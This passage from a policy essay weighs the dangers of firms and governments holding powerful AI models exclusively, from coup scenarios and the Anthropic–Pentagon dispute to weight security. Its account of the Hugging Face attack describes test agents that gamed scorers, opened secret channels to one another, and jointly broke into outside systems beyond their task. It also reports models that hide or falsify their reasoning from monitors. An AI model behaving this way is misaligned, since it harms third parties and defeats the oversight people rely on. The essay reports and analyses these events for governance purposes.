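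Rival AI developers offer less protection against a seizure of power as the leader pulls further ahead. If AI begins to do most AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. A government could also eliminate the rivals by merging them. Rivals also offer little protection against a president who demands obedient robots from all of them.

**Models might refuse** to take part. Developers already train them to reject many harmful requests, and could train them to refuse to help with coups too. But Anthropic made a version of Mythos Preview for testing that had no safeguards, and any developer can do the same in order to misuse a model. A plotter can also divide the work into tasks that look innocent, such as lobbying or searching for software flaws. Refusals are therefore most useful against people who don't control the training, like a general who uses a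 system that somebody else built. A wider gap makes it harder for outsiders to check that a model would refuse its own maker, though it doesn't make the model less likely to refuse.

The most reassuring objection at present is that seizing power still requires people. Robots can't yet hold a city, and even a ruler with a robot army would want the public's acceptance. Davidson himself expects a president with such an army to use as little force as possible, so that people keep seeing the government as legitimate. He also admits that it is a simplification to assume robots would replace human soldiers one for one.

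This objection will weaken as armies and governments automate, whether or not the public has equally good models. The gap between public and privately held models matters mainly for a secret build-up of weapons, which others could more easily detect or counter if they had similar AI. The objection is also weaker against executive coups, because elected leaders have already dismantled democracies with ordinary officials and police, and AI would only have to make that easier.

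**The plotter might lose control of the AI.** Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that a company that can make an AI hide its loyalties from testers should worry that the AI is hiding its own aims from the company. Even a 5% chance of this might deter an executive who already lives comfortably.

Davidson was not convinced, because the company could coach the AI to pass outsiders' tests and still catch it with better tests that the AI had never seen. He conceded that a plotter would need to deploy AI in the army faster than rivals did, and that someone who feared the AI would hesitate to do so. This fear probably deters cautious people most, but they are the least likely to attempt a coup. A reckless plotter who wrongly trusts the AI may carry out a successful coup, and the AI may then take over.

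It is hard to say whether a wider gap between a company's AI and everyone else's would make the company more or less willing to rely on it. More capable AI is more frightening to rely on, but a company that far ahead may also trust its own tests more.

Releasing models to the public would therefore help prevent only some kinds of coup. It could help people find the flaws that a plotter would use to hack military robots, and give auditors better tools to detect secret loyalties, so those dangers count against exclusive access. But if the army's robots obey the president, citizens with an equally good model still can't give the robots orders. That danger is roughly the same whether or not the model is public, so it matters little to the choice between holding and releasing, though it is a reason to control what governments do with AI.

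## How firms and governments have used exclusive access so far

There is no public evidence that a firm or government has tried to seize power with AI, but those that control the best models have used that control for smaller ends. In 2026 Anthropic chose who could use a dangerous model, and for two days it secretly gave worse answers to customers who might be building rival systems. The US government reportedly used Anthropic's model for spying, and it tried to force the company to drop its limits on military use.

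None of these cases amounts to a coup, and some are routine, since every company chooses its customers and every large state spies. But the argument against letting firms and governments hold dangerous AI depends on the assumptions that they have motives to misuse it and that nobody can stop them. These cases provide some evidence about both.

### Worse answers for possible rivals

Anthropic notifies users when Fable 5's filters send a question to an older model. But at the launch on 9 June, Fable 5 itself answered questions about building advanced AI, and Anthropic made those answers less useful without telling users.

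According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system card had disclosed that Anthropic could apply the hidden limit by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it ran, or giving it a small amount of extra training. The limit covered work such as designing the systems that train large models or the chips those models run on. The Stimson Center describes the limit more narrowly, as a defence against rivals training models on Fable 5's answers.

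A researcher who gets a refusal can ask another company's model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may build on it for weeks or wrongly conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called giving such answers "shockingly hostile". The technology blogger Robert Scoble said he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major new model.

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy on 11 June, two days after the launch. It now either refuses such requests or has a weaker model answer them, and it notifies the user in both cases.

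The limit itself remains. *Behold Mythos!* compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's own. Anthropic could have a safety reason that Microsoft would lack, because it counts the automation of AI research among the catastrophic risks it assesses. But the limit also protects Anthropic's business, and customers can't tell which reason mattered more. Anthropic's own researchers can use the model without the limit, which gives the company the kind of growing lead Howard predicted.

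Anthropic also decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days when they use models of this class. It wants the data to catch misuse and has ruled out training new models on it. A developer has to see what its customers are doing to look for misuse, and some of them are its competitors.

Customers forced the change quickly because they could read about the practice in the system card and switch to another provider. It would have been much harder to detect from the answers alone.

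### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic also chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and at first it kept most of their names secret. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that around 40 organisations had access but Anthropic had announced only 12. One unnamed source said the NSA was among the unannounced organisations. The NSA's British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

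CISA, the federal agency that helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services from hackers, did not have the model, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. A testing centre in the Commerce Department was reportedly trying the model out.

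The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic favoured spies over defenders. Nobody has explained why CISA lacked access. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director had just told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like, so it may have been slow to ask. The NSA also does defensive work, and Axios' sources didn't know how it was using the model. Most other organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems.

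The gap still mattered to organisations outside the programme, because security teams at power companies and similar businesses often rely on CISA to share information about threats and help them decide what to fix first. The White House's national cyber director was negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also in talks. These talks were private, so a water company that depended on the outcome had no obvious way to influence them.

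### Mythos and foreign spying

In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, or breaking into other people's systems. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use.

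The Decoder's article reports only that the NSA could use Mythos to break into networks in China and Iran, although its headline refers to operations "against China and Iran". The article identifies no particular operation or result. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's engineers took part in active operations or only prepared the model for people who did.

The work seems to be consistent with Anthropic's rules. The company's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence in January 2026, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic probably sees no conflict with its values, since its demands to the Pentagon were about protecting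 Americans.

People in the countries that the NSA spies on have no such protection. An agency that breaks into networks also has a reason to leave flaws in some of the software that Project Glasswing is meant to fix. If the NSA finds a new flaw with Mythos, it faces the same choice it faced with EternalBlue, and a mistake could again harm people far from the original target.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

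The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had been satisfied with Anthropic's Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used them since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

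In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

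Amodei gave practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. He added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it was not yet reliable enough to control weapons when a mistake could kill people. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

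The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government should decide what the armed forces do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic in a statement of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). In January, he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The Pentagon also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

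This is a serious argument about who should hold power. Voters can't remove Amodei, and people who worry about AI companies becoming too powerful shouldn't automatically want one to overrule a government. But Anthropic's veto was weak in practice. Its two exclusions were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see directly how the Pentagon used the special government version of Claude.

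Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally use to exclude suppliers who might spy or commit sabotage. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

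Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, with different results.

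| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" that might interfere with a system | "Any person" who might do so |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Failure to give Anthropic a proper hearing first | Unconstitutional | Not a reason to overturn the designation |
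| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In California, Lin found that the government's only written justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. The government later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

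Lin didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". She ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but made clear that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that Anthropic lost on one claim, which was that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

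In September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin had struck down only one of the two designations, so the Pentagon could keep relying on the other.

The appeals court upheld that second designation 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The judges pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would break its terms. Lin, who had also considered the refusals, found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly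 to fix the problem.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malice. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The different wording of the two laws explains why only one designation was upheld, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied on what officials said and did at the time. The appeals court saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and its designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin's account seems to fit the breadth of the punishment better, because a failed negotiation over military use doesn't explain a ban on contractors buying Claude for unrelated work. But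 that wider ban was not before the appeals court.

Both cases may continue. The government said it would appeal against Lin's ruling (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*), but there had been no further action in that case as of the autumn (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). In the other case, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court on 13 October for a rehearing. The government urged them on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

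The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but Lin's order still blocks the broader measures.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

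Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they fear other developers will avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get a company designated a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would now also count as a supply chain risk.

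The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but did not want the public to depend on the company. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF objects to a system in which a few powerful people at the Pentagon and an AI company decide in closed negotiations how exposed Americans are to surveillance. It blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. It also notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

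The events of February support the EFF's point. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and it had a deal with one of them by the end of the day it punished Anthropic. A company's refusal protects people only if every capable competitor also refuses and none of them later changes its mind, whereas a privacy statute would bind the government whichever model it used.

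### The export order of June

The government intervened again less than four months later. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The White House responded by applying export controls to both models, which barred all foreign nationals from using them. According to the Stimson Center, the rule was so complicated to follow that Anthropic withdrew both models for all customers, including Americans.

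The stated concern was reasonable, since a jailbreak might have given the public the hacking abilities that Fable 5's filter blocks. But the order was poorly suited to the problem, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted partners already had its hacking abilities without a jailbreak.

This poor fit and the recent quarrel with the Pentagon led some people to suspect a political motive. The Stimson Center considers the suspicion understandable. But officials who had just learned of a serious flaw may also have used the quickest legal tool they had. No court has examined their reasons as Lin examined Hegseth's.

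The withdrawal was temporary, and by September Anthropic had released successors to both models. But foreign governments and companies had learned that Washington could cut them off from a leading American model almost overnight. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by avoiding American AI and probably turning to Chinese systems. Many of those are open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw. A hospital or ministry might sensibly accept a somewhat weaker model for that reason.

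Foreign organisations that had joined Project Glasswing only ten days earlier were in a more awkward position, because a utility that plans its repairs around a restricted American model needs both Anthropic and the US government to keep allowing it access.

### How much these cases prove

A wider release would have prevented some of these problems. CISA could have used Mythos Preview without waiting for permission, although criminals could have used it too. With open weights, researchers could have avoided Anthropic's hidden limit, and the export order could not have taken away copies that people already had.

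The Pentagon dispute is different because the government's power over Anthropic came from its contracts and legal authority, not from having better AI than the public, who could already buy a commercial version of Claude. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have run the model without the company's cooperation. Amodei would then have had little to withhold, and one of the few obstacles to using Claude for mass surveillance would have disappeared.

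No firm or government in these cases used AI to kill large numbers of people or to put itself permanently beyond the law. This is only weak reassurance, because Mythos Preview had existed for less than a year and the public might not hear about the worst misuse for a long time. The NSA, for example, used EternalBlue for more than five years before a leak exposed it.

The cases are better evidence about ordinary motives and about how quickly outsiders can correct a holder. Anthropic warns about concentrated power more than most companies do, yet it adopted a secret limit that favoured itself. Angry customers ended the secrecy in two days. The government was much harder to restrain. Lin temporarily blocked its measures within a month, but the Washington court refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United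 States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war. Nearly nine months after Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full court would hear its case.

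## Theft, accidents and AI agents that escape their holders

A holder can do harm without intending any, if thieves take its model or if the model does something nobody asked for. Howard expected thieves to go after the weights, but he argued in 2023 that developing a model does no harm, since a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it. He wanted governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its development, for example by making people disclose plans to connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He added in a footnote that developers should still consider ethics, but he saw no need to ensure safety at the development stage.

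This was a fair description of how developers made most language models at the time. They mainly trained a model to predict the next word of a text, which gives the model no way to affect anything else. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. If the task is to write or attack software, the model has to run commands on a computer during training. Testers also have to give a model tools if they want to find out what it can do with them.

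Howard's premise survives, because a model in training or under test is in use. His conclusion doesn't, because use now begins during development. In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet without permission while the company was training research models that it did not intend to release. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.)

### What it takes to protect the weights

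RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how to keep a model's weights from being copied and listed 38 ways to steal them, from hacking and bribery to an armed break-in (RAND, 2024). It also set out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step logins, records of who had access |
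| 2 | Professional hackers who try their luck | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

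RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue suggests that even an expert agency can fail to keep a file secret.

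A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing someone copying them out, or of making its outgoing connections too slow for the job. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for security level 5, builds on this idea. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, it would require companies to develop models on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in an even more isolated part of it, behind links that are physically too slow to carry the weights out. Two people would have to approve any critical operation.

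Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't mean either company meets it. Today's AI chips lack some of the protections it calls for. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

The standard is meant to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which may be too late. It was written mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. A company could therefore have a model that needs level 5 protection before that protection exists.

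The best defence against foreign spies would also make access to a model more exclusive, which worries people who fear a coup, because a model on a disconnected network can't answer outside customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built centres that may ease this conflict. They would run trained models at level 5, with equipment that lets data travel in only one direction.

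A rival state might not need the weights. If it learned enough of the techniques and know-how behind a model, it could train a similar one, although it would have to pay for the computing power. In another report, RAND extends its five security levels to this knowledge, which is spread across documents, code, conversations and employees' memories.

### Stolen use and stolen weights

People without permission used Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month the company announced it. They got in through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The OECD classed the case as a hazard because the press coverage described no actual harm. The entry is a short AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that unauthorized access occurred.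 It describes use of the model but doesn't mention theft of the weights.

When outsiders get into a hosted model, the developer can review what they asked and end their access by closing the account. Before that happens, they can do damage or save the model's answers to train an imitation. Thieves who copy the weights, however, can keep running the model indefinitely, with no safeguards or monitoring. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

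RAND's levels measure only how well a company protects its weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still have a contractor with legitimate access who lets outsiders use the model. That risk grows with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. With 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June, it is about 87%. The 1% rate is invented and the partners' risks are surely not independent, but giving more defenders access still makes unauthorized use more likely, even if the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

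A single estimate of the chance of a leak hides the difference between stolen use of a model, which is fairly likely but usually temporary, and theft of its weights, which is less likely but permanent. In the Mythos case, Anthropic could not fully control who used its model, even in the first weeks. But a few intruders whom the company can cut off are much less dangerous than the whole public, so the case is a better argument for checking contractors than for releasing the model.

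### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The most important was a research model for internal use only. The company started tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from the internet and mostly from each other, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

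Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

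Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to complete, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack was pointless even as cheating, because the company's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

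Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details for its internal messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

Hugging Face discovered the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team got its first alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. On the same day, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack,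 and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI could have known about the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and using the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. Staff repaired the service, closed some of the gaps and restarted the hacking tests, but the people leading the response did not realise that agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

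OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same exercises. It already had programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

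OpenAI was therefore running its models in a more dangerous form than its ordinary customers could. This counts strongly against the idea that a dangerous model is safe as long as only its developer has it.

The company has since quarantined the research model's weights, tightened the isolation of its test computers and paused some training. For every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, it now monitors the model's reasoning during any tool use in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

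Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove confidential information from what they published. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings. OpenAI is the only source for that account, though it does not flatter the company.

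### Was it just bad security?

Some people think accounts of the attack make AI sound more sinister than it is. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, rather cautiously.

Two sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. The company then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured environment and switched off its usual safeguards. The sceptics point out that every prominent incident has involved models under test, and they know of no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour by commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They compare the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft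 until something fails.

The argument against letting firms and governments hold dangerous AI doesn't depend on whether AI agents have a will of their own, and the sceptics are probably right that they don't. The sceptics also accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Anthrax has no will, and it escaped at Sverdlovsk because somebody failed to replace a filter. If poor security explains what happened at OpenAI, then the holder of a dangerous model secured it poorly. The comparison with aircraft also helps OpenAI's critics more than its defenders, because manufacturers are supposed to test prototypes where a crash won't hit anyone else.

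Bad security also explains only how the agents got out, not why so many joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active while the attack was spreading and found that over 90% quickly took part. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One stopped because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part and left.

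OpenAI traces part of this to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, its monitors detected that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and secret messages between agents both became more common. A company can fix a badly configured test environment in a few days, but a learned tendency to look for ways around obstacles is harder to remove. A more capable model with the same tendency will find gaps that its predecessor missed.

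### Models that staff don't want to release

By November, some of the people who build these systems doubted that their newest models could ever be safe for the public. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them.

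If that is true, it weakens one of the main protections OpenAI adopted after July, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is much less useful when the reasoning is a cover story.

Some sources believe researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another idea is to keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and let outsiders benefit through narrower products, for example in science and mathematics. This would be close to the restricted service that Howard warned about, although supporters of this idea would fear the model itself as much as its users.

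An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of a model. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The report is hard to weigh because Mills doesn't name any of the more than two dozen sources, and gives no test results, no rate of failed containment and no indication of how many colleagues disagree. That is a lot of sources for a story like this, but they could still be a small minority at companies that employ thousands. Some of what they say fits the public record. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An internal model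 drove the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. The proof is evidence that the unreleased models are very capable, but not evidence of whether they can be controlled.

### Why release wouldn't help

If OpenAI had published the weights of its research model in June, it would still have tested the model in July, so the attack on Hugging Face could have happened anyway. Thousands of other people could also have run the model without monitoring, and some of them might have attacked Hugging Face on purpose. A hosted version with ChatGPT's safeguards would have been much safer than published weights, but those safeguards would have covered only customers' use, and OpenAI's internal tests would have been as badly protected as before.

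The best reason to think otherwise is Lifland's argument that wide use gives people a chance to notice bad behaviour. That argument is weaker here because the trouble started during training, before there was a finished model to release. The useful evidence was in OpenAI's internal records, and its staff saw some of it in May. Outside investigators who could read those records learned a great deal in six days, whereas the public could have used the finished model for months without seeing the records.

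Accidents like these therefore support either better containment or a halt. The case for containment is that OpenAI's failures in July were ordinary. It had monitoring that would probably have caught the agents and safeguards that would have made an attack far less likely, but it used neither. A company that fixes such failures can reasonably keep working with equally capable models.

A halt makes more sense when a company can no longer test a model without a serious chance that it escapes, because the company then has no safe way to learn how dangerous the model is. We can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that point without measurements they haven't published. The draft standard for level 5 is a bad sign, because it has no measures yet specifically for AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere, and the companies are already training models that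 might do so. The standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, counts such models as a form of insider threat, and much of what it proposes against spies would help against them too.

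## Rules that bind those who hold the models

In July 2026 OpenAI had programs that would probably have caught its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had switched them on. A rule could have required OpenAI to use them. If rules could make holders take such precautions, and could also stop their leaders from misusing a model, it might be acceptable for a firm or government to hold a model that is too dangerous to release. The argument against letting them hold one depends on the claim that no available constraint reduces the dangers enough.

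A rule that prevents accidents may do nothing to prevent a coup, so it makes more sense to judge each proposal separately, by which danger it reduces, who could evade it, and whether it would still work if the government were the suspect.

### Rules inside the company

Forethought wants developers to log their own use of AI and have people review the logs. Months of records, read alongside information about each user's job, may reveal a plot that no single request would give away. But because reviewers read the logs after the AI has answered, they can stop only a plotter who needs many answers. If the AI serves in an army, one obeyed order might be enough for the plot to succeed. Logs also help after accidents. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, relied on the agents' messages and records. Companies have a motive to keep fewer logs, though, because a court can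 order them to hand the logs over.

Versions of a model without safeguards are a more direct danger. Forethought suggests that a leader might consider a coup only after an unrestricted AI adviser had pointed out that seizing power was the best way to achieve the leader's aims. A developer could avoid making such a version. If it needs one for a test, it could require several people to approve each use, allow access only through a monitored connection, and delete the version afterwards. These rules are hard to enforce in a laboratory, because researchers often give models extra training, and a little of it can remove the safeguards.

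Forethought proposes dividing the work of developing a model to make secret loyalties harder to insert. One team would write the rules the model should follow, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model. Several people would review the code. After training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it in several places. The fingerprint can reveal later tampering but not a loyalty trained in from the start. Detecting such a loyalty requires an audit, ideally by people who can see the training data.

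The chief executive can most easily evade these rules, because he or she can dismiss the reviewers. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections but still expects them to help. It argues that abolishing a sensible rule would alert colleagues, and that a leader who sees no easy opportunity to seize power may never think of doing so. This is plausible while the company still employs people who would notice, but much less so once AI systems have replaced them.

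Until then, a lot depends on whether employees can safely warn people outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, a channel for warnings is of little use when staff don't know in advance what they may say through it.

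These rules help little when the government is suspected of misuse. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can keep its use out of the company's logs, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

### Who should know what a company has built

A company can easily break its own rules if outsiders don't know which models it is running. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally used systems as the ones that AI researchers in general can see and understand least. The report acknowledges that the public lacks much of the information about how companies use them. It suggests that some existing governance frameworks could in theory cover internal use, but a company can easily contest a duty that depends on a broad reading of them.

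In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects to training AGI in secret because he thinks the secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train it this decade.

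Kokotajlo used to agree with defenders of secrecy that an announcement would make rivals race harder. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to find out whatever the American public knows. He compares the situation to the wartime atomic bomb project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison works less well for other American companies, which are probably worse at spying than the Soviet Union was and might learn that a method works only when it is announced. A developer could reduce this risk by disclosing what a model can do and how staff use it, but not the method.

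When publishing information would help attackers or expose trade secrets, Forethought wants the developer to share it instead with many of its own employees, government officials, expert bodies, and legislators from every major party. Legislators are the most useful of these when the president is under suspicion, because a president can't dismiss them.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

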